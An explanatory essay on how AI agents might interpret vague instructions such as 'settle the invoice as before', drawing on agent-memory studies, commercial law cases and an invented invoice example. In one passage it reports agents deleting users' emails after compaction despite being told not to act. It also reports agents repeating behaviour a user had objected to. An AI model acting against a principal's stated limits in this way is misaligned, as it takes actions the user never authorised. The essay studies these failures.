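# When an AI agent may read a vague instruction as a reference to past practice

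## What "do it as before" asks of an agent

An AI agent is an AI system that uses tools to carry out tasks for a person or organisation, called its principal. It might send an email, edit a file or make a payment. Principals tend to give agents brief instructions that rely heavily on past dealings, as they do with colleagues. "Do it as before", "send the usual report" and "book my flight to Madrid" all leave out details that those dealings might supply. The problem is to decide when an agent may take the missing details from past dealings, when it should do only what the words require, and when it should ask.

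Here, an instruction is vague when it leaves more than one course of action open given what the agent can see. She, Liang and Kang (2026), in *Safeguarding LLM Agents from Misalignment through Provenance Analysis*, define an underspecified request in almost the same way. They distinguish it from ambiguity, which is a property of language, as when a word has two meanings. Underspecification depends on both the words and the available context, so the same sentence can be vague to one agent and clear to another with more context. In their example, a user tells an agent to "handle" a payment request, which could mean paying it, rejecting it, or telling the user about it, and the agent pays. She and colleagues count this as an error even though paying fits one reading of the word, because nothing in the context favoured that reading over the others. If the user had asked for payment on each of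 the last ten occasions, something in the context would favour paying, but whether that would be enough is an open question.

### Pointing back and leaving out

Earlier dealings can bear on an instruction in two ways. In a back-reference, the instruction refers to the past with words like "as before", "the usual" or "same as last month". In an omission, the principal leaves out a detail, and nothing in the wording indicates that the past is relevant.

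Linguists call the assumption behind a phrase like "as before" a presupposition. The speaker takes for granted that there was an earlier occasion and that the listener knows about it. Even "don't do it as before" presupposes an earlier occasion. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes two possible outcomes when speaker and listener don't share the assumption. The listener may adjust their picture of the world to fit it, which is called accommodation, or the assumption may turn out to be false, which is called presupposition failure. People accommodate all the time, mostly without harm. Accommodation is riskier in an agent with access to a bank account, because an agent with no record of an earlier occasion can still suppose there was one, guess what it looked like, and act on that guess.

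Omissions are harder to notice than back-references, which at least prompt a search. *Leto* (Chen and Paracha, 2026) describes a user who asks an agent to book a hotel. The user relies on a wheelchair and said so in an earlier session, but doesn't repeat it. Most memory systems fetch the stored notes that most resemble the request, and a note about a wheelchair doesn't much resemble a request for a hotel. So the agent books a room that fits the instruction as worded but that the user can't use.

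An agent may also fail to use a record it has in view. Chen and Paracha tested this with PrefEval, a benchmark that measures whether an agent follows a preference the user stated earlier and doesn't restate. An agent built on GPT-4o-mini had the full conversation in front of it, including the preference, and properly followed the preference in 3.3% of its answers. GPT-4o-mini is a small, old model, so the figure is a poor guide to how current agents perform. Accuracy was 60.5% with Leto, the system they propose, which writes a short profile of the user before any request arrives and gives it to the agent with every request, whether or not it seems relevant.

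Back-references and omissions raise the same three questions: whether the instruction refers to past practice, what that practice was, and whether it covers this case. A back-reference more or less settles the first question but leaves the other two open, since "as before" doesn't specify whether the amount, method, timing or recipient should stay the same. With an omission, even the first question is open. Someone who has always flown to Madrid in the morning and now says "book my flight to Madrid" may want another morning flight, or may have chosen mornings because of meetings that no longer take place.

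### Where an agent's past comes from

A human assistant asked to do a task "as before" has some memory, good or poor, of doing it, but the language model inside an agent keeps nothing from one session to the next by default. *Context engineering* (He, 2026), a guide for developers from Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, notes that even after a completed run, the next session starts with no memory of what the agent learned. The agent can therefore know how a task was done before only by reading text about it.

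Some of that text is the current conversation. The agent has its exact words as long as they fit in the model's context window, the limited amount of text the model can take in at once. Du (2026) calls this working memory in *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents*, a survey of the field.

An agent may also have stored memory, which consists of notes that the agent or the software around it saves outside the context window and loads again later. These notes can be records of single events or general statements distilled from them. In Du's example of distilling, a user corrects the format of a date on 5 January, 12 January and 1 February, and the system then stores the statement that the user prefers day, month, year. That statement leaves out the dates of the corrections, the documents in question, and any hint of whether the user would want the same format in a letter to an American client.

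An agent can also retrieve records by searching past conversations, emails, files or a ledger. Consumer products combine this search with stored memory. Anthropic's help page *Use Claude's chat search and memory to build on previous context* describes searching old chats and saving topics to memory as separate features, each with its own switch. Anthropic has also connected the memory of its chat product with that of Cowork, its product for handing over whole tasks. According to Anthropic's *Claude's memory works everywhere, and you decide what's in it*, if a user explains in chat how their team defines its metrics, Cowork will use those definitions in every quarterly review it builds afterwards. A remark in chat can therefore determine how an agent does a task the user assigns months later.

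Finally, agents read summaries they wrote themselves. When a long session approaches the limit of the context window, the software prompts the model to summarise the work so far, discards the original, and carries on from the summary. Developers call this compaction. He tested one such summary for six details from the documents the agent had read. It contained all three main facts but none of the three obscure ones.

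Each of these can be incomplete, as the companies acknowledge. OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT* says that memory does not retain every detail of every conversation and that ChatGPT doesn't search a user's history for every response. Claude's memory leaves out some things on purpose. Anthropic's help page lists financial account numbers among the items Claude never saves, even at the user's request.

Summaries also lose some kinds of information more than others, which is a problem for anybody who relies on "as before". Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, examined real sessions between programmers and coding agents. Compaction dropped instructions about how to work and what not to touch roughly six times as often as it dropped descriptions of what to build. Their explanation is that an agent can recover the state of its work by rereading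 its files, but an instruction like "leave that folder alone" often exists only in the conversation. A summary can therefore keep the task but lose the instructions for how to do it, which are usually what a phrase like "as before" refers to.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Context Compaction*, measured the loss more directly. They planted side constraints, which are instructions that limit how an agent does a task without changing its goal, in long histories and then had various systems compact them. On average 17% of the constraints survived, but one model kept 98% in one setting and under 7% in another. In a separate test, the user asked an agent to suggest emails to delete from an inbox and added "don't act until I tell you to". Before compaction, the agent deleted nothing in any of 100 sessions. After compaction and a neutral prompt to continue, it deleted emails in 30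 of them, and in 28 of those 30 the constraint was missing from the summary.

An agent's memory can also hold more than the user said or agreed to. In *Knowing the User Is Not Knowing What We Established*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) describe an assistant that offers to decline cold sales pitches from now on without checking with the user. The user agrees in one version of the history and changes the subject in another. Only the user who agreed has authorised anything, but a memory system that records the offer and not the reply will store the same thing for both. In two working personal agents, Chen and colleagues found that 86% to 100% of the stored proposals that users had never taken up were recorded as confirmed information or as facts about the user. *Manufactured Confidence* (2026) traces a related fault to the moment of recording, when a memory product can rewrite a hedged remark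 as a settled statement that the agent later obeys. For example, "I suppose the cheaper courier would do this time" could become "prefers the cheaper courier".

### How commercial law treats past conduct

Courts had to decide what past conduct means long before AI agents existed. In the United States, the main text on this question is section 1-303 of the Uniform Commercial Code (UCC), a model statute on commercial transactions that the states enact as their own law. It defines three kinds of conduct that can bear on what an agreement means. The definitions here follow New York's version, as given in the New York State Senate's *Course of Performance, Course of Dealing, and Usage of Trade* (2014).

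A *course of performance* is a sequence of conduct under one agreement that involves repeated occasions for one party to perform. The other party must know what the performance is like, have a chance to object, and either accept it or let it pass without objection. For example, a bakery signs a one-year contract for flour "every morning". The mill's driver arrives at half past ten each day, the staff take in the sacks, and nobody complains. After three months, the bakery will struggle to argue that "morning" meant six o'clock.

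A *course of dealing* is a sequence of conduct in earlier transactions between the same parties that can fairly be seen as giving them a shared understanding of what their words and actions mean. If a café has placed a dozen separate orders with the same roaster, each for five kilos of coffee ground for filter, and the owner then writes "the usual, please", the phrase means another five kilos of coffee ground for filter.

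A *usage of trade* is a practice so regular in a place, vocation or trade that people are justified in expecting others to observe it, even others they have never met. A builder who orders two-by-fours from an American timber yard gets boards that measure one and a half inches by three and a half, and has no grounds for complaint, because that is what "two-by-four" means in the trade.

The UCC's official comments to these rules, which appear with the DC Code's *Course of performance, course of dealing, and usage of trade* (2019), use the date of the agreement to separate dealing from performance. Conduct before the agreement can form a course of dealing, and conduct under it a course of performance. The comments also relax an old English requirement that a custom be ancient or universal, so a new practice counts if most decent dealers follow it. They reject the "lay-dictionary" reading of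 a commercial agreement. Its meaning comes from the parties' language and actions together, read against commercial practice, which can supplement even a formal written contract. Where words and conduct can't be reconciled, the words prevail. This approach predates section 1-303, as the Hawaii State Legislature's *Comments to Official Text* has the same passage attached to the section that 1-303 replaced.

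That makes commercial law a useful comparison for agent design, though the details of its definitions are more useful than its general attitude. Repetition alone doesn't meet any of them. A course of performance requires that the other side knew about the conduct and could object to it, and a course of dealing requires conduct that supports an understanding both sides share. A log of an agent's past actions records that something happened several times, but it may not record who knew about it or who could have stopped it. The personal agents that Chen and colleagues inspected were losing this kind of information.

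The main difference is that a court rules after the event, while an agent must act before anyone rules. The court hears from both parties, each with a reason to produce whatever records help their side, and it can take months to decide what "the usual" meant and who should pay for the misunderstanding. The agent works from whatever it happens to retrieve from memory, and its mistake may be a payment that nobody can reverse. But unlike a court, it can ask the principal what they mean before anything has gone wrong.

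### The Halden invoice

In an invented case that will serve as a running example, a manager tells an accounts agent, "Settle the Halden invoice as before." Halden is a supplier whose six earlier monthly invoices were each for between 3,900 and 4,300 euros. The company paid them from its operating account, and the manager received a receipt each time. The new invoice is for 9,800 euros and gives new bank details.

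| | Six earlier invoices | New invoice |
|---|---|---|
| Amount | 3,900 to 4,300 euros each | 9,800 euros |
| Bank details | As Halden first gave them | New |
| Paid from | Operating account | Not yet paid |
| Receipt to the manager | Each time | Not yet paid |

The manager is plainly referring to past practice, but several descriptions of that practice fit the same six payments: "pay whatever Halden bills, from the operating account", "pay Halden's monthly charge of about 4,000 euros", and "send money to this particular bank account and give the manager a receipt". The new invoice fits the broadest description, but under the other two, paying it would be something the company has not done before.

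Much also depends on what the agent can see. If it works only from a stored note that reads "Halden: monthly, operating account, send receipt", it may not be able to tell that the bank details have changed, and a memory like Claude's would not have kept the old account number. It would have to compare the new invoice with earlier ones. If the manager had said only "settle the Halden invoice", the case would be one of omission, because the manager would not have specified an account or explicitly invited the agent to look back.

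There are three competing views on what the agent should do with an instruction like this: use past practice to fill in what is missing, follow only what the words say, or ask.

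## The view that past practice should fill the gap

On this view, an agent that receives a vague instruction should handle the task as it and the principal have handled such tasks before, unless it has a reason not to. A manager who writes "settle the Halden invoice as before" can expect a payment from the operating account and a receipt without mentioning either. Support for this view comes mainly from contract law and research on conversation, and there is now some evidence from agents.

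### Agreements that include past dealings

Karl Llewellyn, the law professor who led the drafting of the UCC, thought that merchants make their agreements partly through what they do, so a court that reads only the document will miss some of what they agreed. The UCC therefore defines an agreement to include past dealings, and a court can consider them without first finding the text unclear. An agent that took the same approach would treat its history with its principal as part of the instruction.

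English judges had used past dealings in a similar way before the UCC existed. The House of Lords' *Hillas & Company Ltd v Arcos Ltd* (1932) concerned Hillas, an English timber merchant, and Arcos, the company through which the Soviet government traded in Britain. In May 1930 they signed a short document under which Hillas would buy 22,000 standards (roughly 4.7 cubic metres each) of Russian softwood "of fair specification" during the 1930 season. The document also gave Hillas an option to buy 100,000 standards in 1931. The option, as printed in Lloyd's Law Reports' *Hillas & Co., Ltd. v. Arcos, Ltd* (1932), fixes a quantity, a year and a 5% reduction on the official price list, but not the kind, quality or size of timber. Russian softwood came as redwood or whitewood, in various qualities and many sizes, and a buyer's choice among them helped determine the port it shipped from.

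By the time Hillas took up the option in December 1930, Arcos had sold the whole 1931 output to another buyer. Arcos first argued that the two companies had cancelled their agreement, but a jury found that they hadn't. At the later hearing on damages, Arcos argued for the first time that there had never been a binding contract for 1931, because the document didn't describe the goods well enough. The judge rejected this argument and awarded Hillas £30,000. The Court of Appeal unanimously accepted the argument, but the House of Lords restored the award.

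The Lords read the option together with the rest of the document, so that "100,000 standards" meant 100,000 standards of fair specification, as in the 1930 sale. They had good reason to think the phrase was workable, since both companies knew the trade and had carried out that sale without difficulty. The case note *WN Hillas and Co Ltd v Arcos Ltd* draws the general rule that a court may imply terms from the parties' previous business dealings. Those dealings had a fairly modest role in this case, because the missing words came from the same document and the 1930 sale was evidence that the companies could act on them.

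In *Hillas*, a literal reading of the option would have benefited Arcos, which complained of vagueness only after it had sold the timber elsewhere and lost on its first defence. Hillas would have lost everything, though it had relied on an understanding that neither side had found hard to apply the year before. People instruct their agents in much the same way as business people record agreements. LexisNexis' *Commercial agreements* notes that business people often record even their most important agreements "in crude and summary fashion", and that courts therefore try to read them fairly and broadly, though they won't make a contract where none exists.

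### The price of asphalt in Hawaii

Past conduct played a larger part in *Nanakuli Paving and Rock Company v. Shell Oil Company* (1981), decided by the Ninth Circuit, a US federal appeals court. Nanakuli was the second-largest paving contractor in Hawaii and bought all its asphalt from Shell. Their 1969 contract set the price as "Shell's Posted Price at time of delivery". In January 1974 Shell raised the price from $44 to $76 a ton and refused to charge the old price for 7,200 tons that Nanakuli had already committed to jobs.

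This was a serious problem for a paving company because the government agencies that awarded the largest contracts on Oahu refused clauses that would let a contractor pass on a rise in the cost of materials. Nanakuli argued that Shell owed it price protection, which meant charging the old price for work that Nanakuli had priced before the increase. The written contract did not mention price protection. But Shell had raised its price only twice before under the contract, in 1970 and 1971, and both times it had held the old price for Nanakuli, first for four months and then for three. Suppliers of crushed rock, the other main ingredient of paving, routinely did the same for their customers, and so did Chevron, the only other asphalt supplier. A jury awarded Nanakuli $220,800. The trial judge set the verdict aside, but the appeals court reinstated it.

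Shell objected that the rock suppliers belonged to a different trade, so their habits couldn't bind a seller of asphalt. The court replied that Oahu was a tiny market that Shell's local representative knew well. Nanakuli said he visited its offices at least once a week and sometimes helped prepare its bids.

Shell also argued that in 1970 and 1971 it had merely waived its price term, making a concession each time that left the term intact. The court held that a jury could reasonably see those two occasions as evidence of what Shell itself understood the contract to require. Two occasions is not many, but the question had not come up at any other time. Shell's argument had some support, because a Nanakuli executive testified that he learned only afterwards that the representative had to ask the mainland for permission at each price increase, which makes price protection look more like a favour.

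Shell's remaining argument was that, under the UCC, a contract's words prevail over a practice that conflicts with them. The court accepted the rule but found no conflict, holding that a practice may modify the apparent meaning of a written term as long as it doesn't totally negate it. Price protection applied only when prices rose, and only to work already committed, so the posted price still governed every other sale. The court read the UCC as requiring it to "look beyond the printed pages of the contract", and there it found that everyone in the local trade took an exception to the price term for granted.

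The court held only that a jury could reach this reading on the evidence, not that it was the only reasonable one. The evidence was also unusually rich, since the two companies had built up their business on the island together and Nanakuli had even painted its trucks "Shell white". Few agents will have such a full record of what their principals understood. Still, anyone who read only the price term would not have known about an exception that mattered a great deal to Nanakuli.

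### What speakers leave out

People also rely on shared history in ordinary conversation. In *Using Language* (1996), the psychologist Herbert Clark described how speakers draw on common ground, the knowledge and assumptions that two people share and know they share. Speakers choose their words to fit it and leave out much of what it contains. A father who texts his wife "can you get him today?" doesn't need to say which child, which school or what time.

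Susan Brennan and Clark studied how pairs build up this kind of understanding in *Conceptual Pacts and Lexical Choice in Conversation* (1996). In their experiments, one person described pictures of everyday objects so that a partner could put them in the right order. When the pictures included several kinds of shoe, the speaker had to use a specific word such as "loafer". When a later set had only one shoe, "shoe" would have been enough, but speakers tended to keep saying "loafer". They did so more when the pair had used the word more often, and less with a new partner. Brennan and Clark called these temporary agreements about how to describe something conceptual pacts.

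If people talk to agents in the same way, then the meaning of a brief instruction depends partly on what the principal and the agent have done together. The principal chose the words for a listener who knew that history, so an agent that ignores it is answering a different request from the one the principal made. A literal reading can therefore be a misunderstanding, even if it looks cautious.

The experiments also suggest that a pact holds only between the people who made it. If the Halden manager goes on leave and a colleague writes "as before", the agent can't assume that the colleague means the same thing. Common ground must also be mutual. A note in the agent's memory that the user has never seen isn't common ground, and the user may not expect the agent to rely on it. Common ground is also missing when a user refers to earlier sessions and the agent has lost its record of them.

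People leave things out for other reasons, too. *Generative Gap Filling* (Arbel and Hoffman, 2026) discusses why a contract may be silent on some point. The parties may have disagreed and chosen not to settle the matter, shared an understanding and thought it not worth writing down, or never thought about it. Past dealings are a good guide where there was a shared understanding. Where the parties disagreed, there is no common intention to recover, and where nobody thought about the matter, past dealings offer at best a guess at what the parties would have said. The Halden manager may have left out the operating account because it was obvious, but if the manager never opened the new invoice, the silence about the new bank details is not evidence of what the manager wanted done about them.

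### How well agents learn from the past

In *PersonalAlign*, Lyu, Chen and colleagues (2026) start from Clark's idea and test whether agents that operate phone apps can fill in what users leave out. Their benchmark, AndroidIntent, draws on about 20,000 records of how 91 people used their phones over two months. They used the first 80% of each person's records as history and drew the tests from the rest. They identified 775 test tasks that reflected an established preference, such as buying from a particular shopping app, and 215 that belonged to a routine, such as a regular sign-in or alarm.

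To create the vague instructions, a GPT model wrote versions of each request that omitted the preference, and human annotators picked the version that best matched what the user probably meant. For example, a request to order cat food on a named app might become "order cat food". An agent could always recover the omitted detail from the person's history.

All six models tested did worse with the vague versions. They still chose the right type of action, such as a tap or a swipe, almost as often as before, but they more often got details wrong, such as which app to open. The share of steps they got fully right fell by roughly 20%, and a cumulative score that penalises early mistakes more heavily fell by roughly 45%.

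Lyu and colleagues then added a memory system of their own, HIM-Agent. It groups similar past tasks by comparing both the wording of the requests and the actions that followed, and it gives the agent a typical example from the group that fits. With the model Qwen3-VL, the cumulative score on vague instructions changed as follows:

| What Qwen3-VL had to work with | Cumulative score |
|---|---|
| Vague instruction, no history | 26.6 |
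| Vague instruction and recent records | 33.2 |
| Vague instruction and similar records found by search | 35.4 |
| Vague instruction and HIM-Agent | 42.3 |
| Complete instruction, no history | 52.9 |

Using the memory raised the score by 15.7 points over having no history, which recovered about three-fifths of the points lost to vagueness. When Lyu and colleagues removed the comparison of actions and grouped tasks by wording alone, the score fell to 37.3. Users' past actions therefore provided information that their requests did not, as Llewellyn would have expected of merchants.

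For the routines, the agent received no instruction and had to decide whether to suggest something. When it was simply shown recent records, 70.8% of its suggestions came at a time when the user wanted help. HIM-Agent raised this share, called precision, to 78.1%, but the agent still made a suggestion in 49% of the situations where no help was needed.

These results are good evidence that an agent can fill gaps from a user's history when the history contains the answer. Lyu and colleagues selected tasks whose answers were in the history. In everyday use, an agent doesn't know in advance whether a request follows a pattern, and for most of the 91 people, one-off requests outnumbered both preferences and routines.

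### Remembering how the user wants to be consulted

Past dealings can also indicate how often a user wants the agent to ask. Someone may be happy for an agent to reschedule work meetings on its own but want to approve every message to family. If the agent forgets this, it will either keep asking questions the user has already answered or act when it should have waited.

In *Why Bother Me Again?*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents remember such preferences. They modelled four simulated users on television characters, changing the names and places. Each user had 14 preferences about matters such as how much the agent should explain, when it should act alone and how it should request missing information, with separate settings for work and private life. The users and agents went through 99 sessions over four simulated months. The users never named the setting they wanted,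 so the agent had to learn it from their reactions. Li and colleagues then checked whether the agent chose the right setting in new sessions.

Agents with no memory chose correctly 49.6% of the time, little better than the 45.2% expected by chance. File memory, in which the agent keeps notes in a text file and reads the whole file each time, raised this to 59.2%, but it also led agents to apply some preferences in contexts where they didn't belong. Three systems that retrieve the closest matches from a store of past material scored about 50%, no better than having no memory. The models chose correctly at least 96% of the time when Li and colleagues told them which setting the user wanted.

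Li and colleagues looked at what the agents could see when they chose. The search-based systems had supplied a relevant preference in only 7 of 334 sampled cases, compared with 60 of 111 for file memory. In one case, a user had objected to an unprompted reminder from an agent. All three search-based systems had stored the objection, but none retrieved it. One retrieved only the reminder, so the agent saw what it had done but not how the user had responded, and it wrongly chose to keep reaching out unprompted. An agent with this kind of memory could follow its past practice faithfully and repeat what the user had asked it to stop doing.

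Preferences about how to request information and handle several topics at once were the hardest, with scores between 34% and 44% whatever the memory system. Some agents identified the preference correctly, choosing to gather details step by step, but still asked too little and acted on assumptions.

For now, the results are a practical problem for the view that past practice should fill the gap, although they come from only four simulated users and better memory systems may do much better. The argument from common ground may correctly describe what users mean, but an agent can act on it only if it can find the relevant past, including the user's side of it.

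### Where a record of past dealings helps most

A capable model can often guess what a typical user wants without any record of that user. Arbel and Hoffman's experiments give some idea of how accurate such guesses can be. They removed a negotiated clause from each of three real contracts and described a situation in which the clause would matter. Readers saw the rest of the contract and chose among four accounts of what the missing clause provided. Members of the public were right 55% of the time, lawyers 59%, and six language models 88%.

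Much of this success depended on what such contracts usually contain. When Arbel and Hoffman gave the models only each contract's title, the models still scored 68%. Without the text, they did no worse on contracts for a lawyer's contingency fee and a supply of bottles, but their accuracy fell almost to chance on a contract involving an artist, apparently an unusual deal of its kind.

In a second study, of 119 recent commercial contracts, the models' overall accuracy was similar, at 87%. They were right 93.6% of the time when the missing clause matched the usual legal or market default, but only 59.8% of the time when the parties had departed from it. Arbel and Hoffman treat this split as suggestive, because they had a model sort the clauses and experts might sort some of them differently. All six models failed on the same five contracts, and in each the missing clause reversed a convention.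 One such clause let a licensee pass its rights on to anyone without asking the licensor. On two of the five, all six models gave the same wrong answer, so agreement among models is weak evidence that a guess about an unusual deal is right.

These findings support the claim that people's words and circumstances often reveal what they left out. They also suggest that a record of past dealings matters most when a user departs from the norm. This is an inference, since Arbel and Hoffman gave the models the text of a contract, not a history of dealings. But a model that already gets 93.6% of ordinary clauses right could gain at most about 6 points on them from a perfect record, compared with about 40 on unusual clauses. The difference might be larger for agents, because an instruction of five or six words gives them much less to reason from than a contract does.

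The errors that Li and colleagues observed fit this inference. When a user's preferences differed between work and private life, or had changed over time, most of the model's wrong choices were the ones it tended to make without memory. In the Halden case, a good model would probably guess that the company pays suppliers from its operating account. It would have much less reason to guess that this manager wants a receipt every time, so it needs the record of the six earlier payments to learn that.

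## The view that the present words should control

On this view, an agent should follow the words of the instruction and not add terms based on how it handled similar tasks before. "Settle the Halden invoice" means pay the invoice. The instruction doesn't mention a receipt, and six earlier receipts don't make one part of it. A manager who wants a receipt can easily ask for one. Some products already lean toward this approach on questions of permission. Anthropic, for example, uses a classifier to check an agent's actions against the user's own messages.

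The legal scholars who defend this view for contracts mostly accept that past conduct is informative. They worry that people who expect others to treat their conduct as a commitment will change how they behave, usually for the worse.

### A court run by grain merchants

Lisa Bernstein, in *Merchant Law in a Merchant Court* (1996), studied how the National Grain and Feed Association, an American trade body, resolves disputes among its members. The association has arbitrated these disputes since 1896, using arbitrators who are experts in the trade. It requires members to use its arbitration and can expel those who ignore an award.

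Bernstein found that arbitrators who know the trade decline to let trade usage, course of dealing or course of performance vary a written term or one of the association's rules, even though they should be good at applying the working norms that the UCC's drafters wanted courts to find. Critics of the UCC had mostly complained that judges know too little about a trade to identify its customs, and that proving a custom in court is expensive, but neither complaint explains why expert arbitrators would stick to the text.

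Bernstein's explanation is that merchants follow one set of norms while they expect to keep trading with each other and want a different set once the relationship has broken down. She calls these relationship-preserving norms and end-game norms. Benoliel (2019), in *The Course of Performance Doctrine in Commercial Contracts*, retells one of her examples, about small feed merchants. Their contracts often require officially supervised weights, but in practice they accept the weights from each other's own scales, because official weighing is expensive. A judge who looked at their conduct might conclude that they had dropped the requirement. Yet they keep writing it into their contracts, and according to Bernstein they want an arbitrator to enforce it if they fall out.

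Bernstein's evidence comes from the grain trade, which suits a strict approach. The trade association's detailed rules on the formation of contracts, performance, breach and damages give arbitrators a lot of text to work with. According to Gillette (2004), defenders of the UCC reply that she has at most identified some conditions in which reading custom into contracts works badly. In *Custom in the Courts* (2015), Bernstein later examined trade usage cases decided under the UCC from 1970 to 2007 and questioned the factual assumptions behind the UCC's approach. Unlike a grain contract, however, an instruction to an agent may be only five words long, with no detailed set of rules behind it.

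### How favours turn into rules

Bernstein also argues that enforcing flexible conduct makes people less flexible. Benoliel illustrates the argument with an example from the contracts scholar Robert Hillman. A client and a gardener agree that he will mow her lawn every Saturday. Throughout July he mows on Sundays instead, and she doesn't object. A court may find that this course of performance changed the contract, in which case she can no longer insist on Saturdays.

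Suppose she knows this in advance. A single Sunday would do her no harm, but accepting it could weaken her right to Saturdays, so she objects the first time and the gardener loses the convenience. If every favour may become a rule, people grant fewer favours, and a doctrine meant to respect flexible dealing ends up discouraging it. Legal scholars call this the rigidity effect.

If a user asks for a report every Friday but lets one arrive on Monday because nobody needs it that week, the agent may start treating Monday as the agreed day. The user then has a reason to correct every small departure, even harmless ones, and supervising the agent takes up more of the time it was supposed to save.

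The argument assumes that people foresee the effect of their leniency and have no easy way to avoid it. Hillman himself criticises the argument. A court can treat leniency as a waiver, as Shell wanted the court in Hawaii to do, and people can also make clear that they are only granting a favour. The law firm Benesch advises companies to document their objections and reserve their rights in writing. A user can do much the same by replying "fine, just this once", though this helps only if the agent's memory keeps the reply as well as the late report.

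### What companies write into their contracts

If Bernstein is right about what merchants want, we would expect companies to try to stop their conduct from changing their contracts. Benoliel checked this in 1,550 commercial contracts, including distribution, consulting, licensing and manufacturing agreements, that companies filed with the US Securities and Exchange Commission between January 2013 and January 2018. He found that 1,241 of them, or 80%, contained a no-oral-modification clause, which requires any change to be in writing. Conduct isn't writing, so the clause is also an attempt to rule out changes by course of performance, although some courts refuse to enforce it. Benoliel concluded that the law should reverse its default for sophisticated companies, so that conduct could change a contract only if the contract said so.

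One objection is that lawyers paste in such clauses without much thought. Benoliel replies that the clauses tend to appear alongside others that require writing. Among contracts that required any waiver to be in writing, 98% also had a no-oral-modification clause, compared with 66% of the rest. But a law firm's template containing all these clauses would produce the same pattern. Benoliel also gives a better reply, that companies file only contracts that matter to their investors and probably have lawyers read those with care.

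The clause is also a limited measure of what companies want. It stops conduct from changing a contract, but doesn't address a court's use of conduct to interpret an unclear term. Benoliel's figures therefore support an agent that refuses to let its habits override a clear instruction, but offer little support for one that ignores past practice when the instruction is unclear.

### The price of a more accurate reading

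In *Contract Theory and the Limits of Contract Law*, Schwartz and Scott (2003) defend a text-based approach on grounds of cost. Their argument covers only contracts between firms, which they define to exclude businesses such as a gift shop run by a retired teacher. On their approach, a court would normally interpret a contract using only its text, an account of how the parties performed, a dictionary and the judge's general knowledge. It would not hear about earlier dealings, conduct that might reveal what the terms meant, negotiations, drafts or trade custom unless the parties had asked for a broader inquiry. Schwartz and Scott accept that such evidence can make a ruling more accurate but argue that most firms wouldn't want to pay for it.

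Suppose a buyer will receive a payoff of *s* if the court reads the contract correctly. A court that relies on the text will sometimes make mistakes, so the actual payoff is *s* + *ε*, where *ε* is the effect of the mistake. If the court is unbiased, its mistakes help the buyer as much as they hurt, so *ε* averages zero and the expected payoff is still *s*. More evidence would make large mistakes less likely, but leave the average unchanged and make the trial more expensive. A firm that cares only about its average result would choose the cheaper trial.

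This reasoning fails when mistakes don't cancel out. Schwartz and Scott consider a seller whose buyer can reject goods that fall short of the contract in any respect. If the court sets the required quality too low, the seller still receives only the price. If it sets the quality too high, the buyer can reject the goods and negotiate a lower price. They write the seller's expected payoff as

*βk* + (1 − *β*)(⅔*k* + ⅓*r*)

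where *k* is the contract price, *r* is the renegotiated price, and *β* is the probability that the court is certain to find the right answer. Otherwise, the court is equally likely to set the quality correctly, too low or too high. With a price of 100, a renegotiated price of 70 and a *β* of one half, the seller can expect only 95. Better evidence raises *β*, so it has some value to the seller. Schwartz and Scott think that most firms would still prefer the narrow approach, but they make exceptions for highly specialised goods, for especially informative evidence such as a clear custom, and for contracts on which a firm's survival depends.

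The trade-off is different for an agent, because comparing a new invoice with six old ones takes very little effort compared with a trial, and an agent's mistakes often don't cancel out. If it sends 9,800 euros to a thief, a lucky mistake elsewhere is unlikely to make up for the loss.

Schwartz and Scott have another argument that applies better to agents. In a passage that Benoliel quotes, they say that how firms behave while on good terms shows how they want typical cases handled, whereas courts see the unusual cases for which the firms wrote the contract. Their later article, *Contract Interpretation Redux* (2010), adds that firms pay to put obligations in writing partly so that they can insist on them when it matters. Similarly, the Halden manager's acceptance of six routine payments is evidence of how to handle routine payments, and an invoice for more than twice the usual amount, with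 new bank details, is not routine.

Scott had made a related argument with Charles Goetz in *The Limits of Expanded Choice* (1985). They argued that terms implied from custom and conduct don't always help, even though parties who dislike them can write something else. If courts read express terms against a background of past practice, they may read the old practice back into a term meant to change it, so the parties must work harder to write one that holds. A manager who writes "pay Halden from the reserve account this time" could have the same trouble with an agent that gives its memory too much weight and mistakes the change for an error.

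Goetz and Scott saw some value in conduct. Benoliel reports that they thought repeated experience of an unlikely event could show how the parties wanted to handle something they had overlooked when drafting. But they also warned that a supposed pattern may rest on too few occasions for an observer to tell a valid inference from a spurious one.

Even this view leaves some room for practice. Schwartz and Scott confine their theory of interpretation to cases where the parties tried to solve a problem in words, and they treat filling gaps as a separate task. *Rethinking the Uniformity Norm in Commercial Law* similarly applies plain meaning to a contract's express terms and treats commercial practice as the natural source of default rules. Many instructions to agents are vague because they have gaps, and the case for plain meaning is much weaker for those instructions.

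### Fixed rules of interpretation for AI models

Different AI models can read the principles that developers write for them differently. In *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence*, He, Nadeem and colleagues (2025) tested whether giving models a fixed rule of interpretation makes their readings more consistent. They adapted 56 principles from the constitution that Anthropic published for Claude in 2023 and asked five open models whether chatbot responses in real conversations complied with each one. For 20 of the principles, at least one model disagreed with the others in more than half of the conversations.

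He and his colleagues then had the models judge 5,000 conversations using the five principles that caused the most disagreement. The models did this once without guidance and once under each of twelve strategies based on the canons that American judges use to read statutes. The Narrow strategy is to apply the ordinary meaning of the words without guessing at their purpose. The Broad strategy is to serve the purpose, even if that means departing from the literal text.

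The measure of disagreement was Shannon entropy. With five models answering yes or no, it is 0 when they all agree, about 0.72 when one dissents, and about 0.97 when they split three to two. The averages were as follows:

| Principle, in brief | No guidance | Narrow | Broad | Best of the twelve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recognise a right to equality and fair treatment | 0.81 | 0.79 | 0.75 | 0.55 |
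| Show a desire solely for humanity's benefit | 0.76 | 0.61 | 0.68 | 0.57 |
| Be flexible and prefer human control | 0.64 | 0.50 | 0.66 | 0.43 |
| Make few unsupported assumptions about the user | 0.59 | 0.47 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Show caution and conservative judgment | 0.56 | 0.55 | 0.48 | 0.42 |

Guidance usually reduced disagreement. The average across the five principles fell from 0.67 without guidance to 0.58 under Narrow and 0.59 under Broad, so the models were about as consistent when they read for purpose as when they kept to the words. No strategy worked best for every principle. The models were fairly small and are now old, and they were judging compliance with general principles, not carrying out instructions. Still, the results suggest that telling a model how to read a text helps, but they don't show that the model should read it literally.

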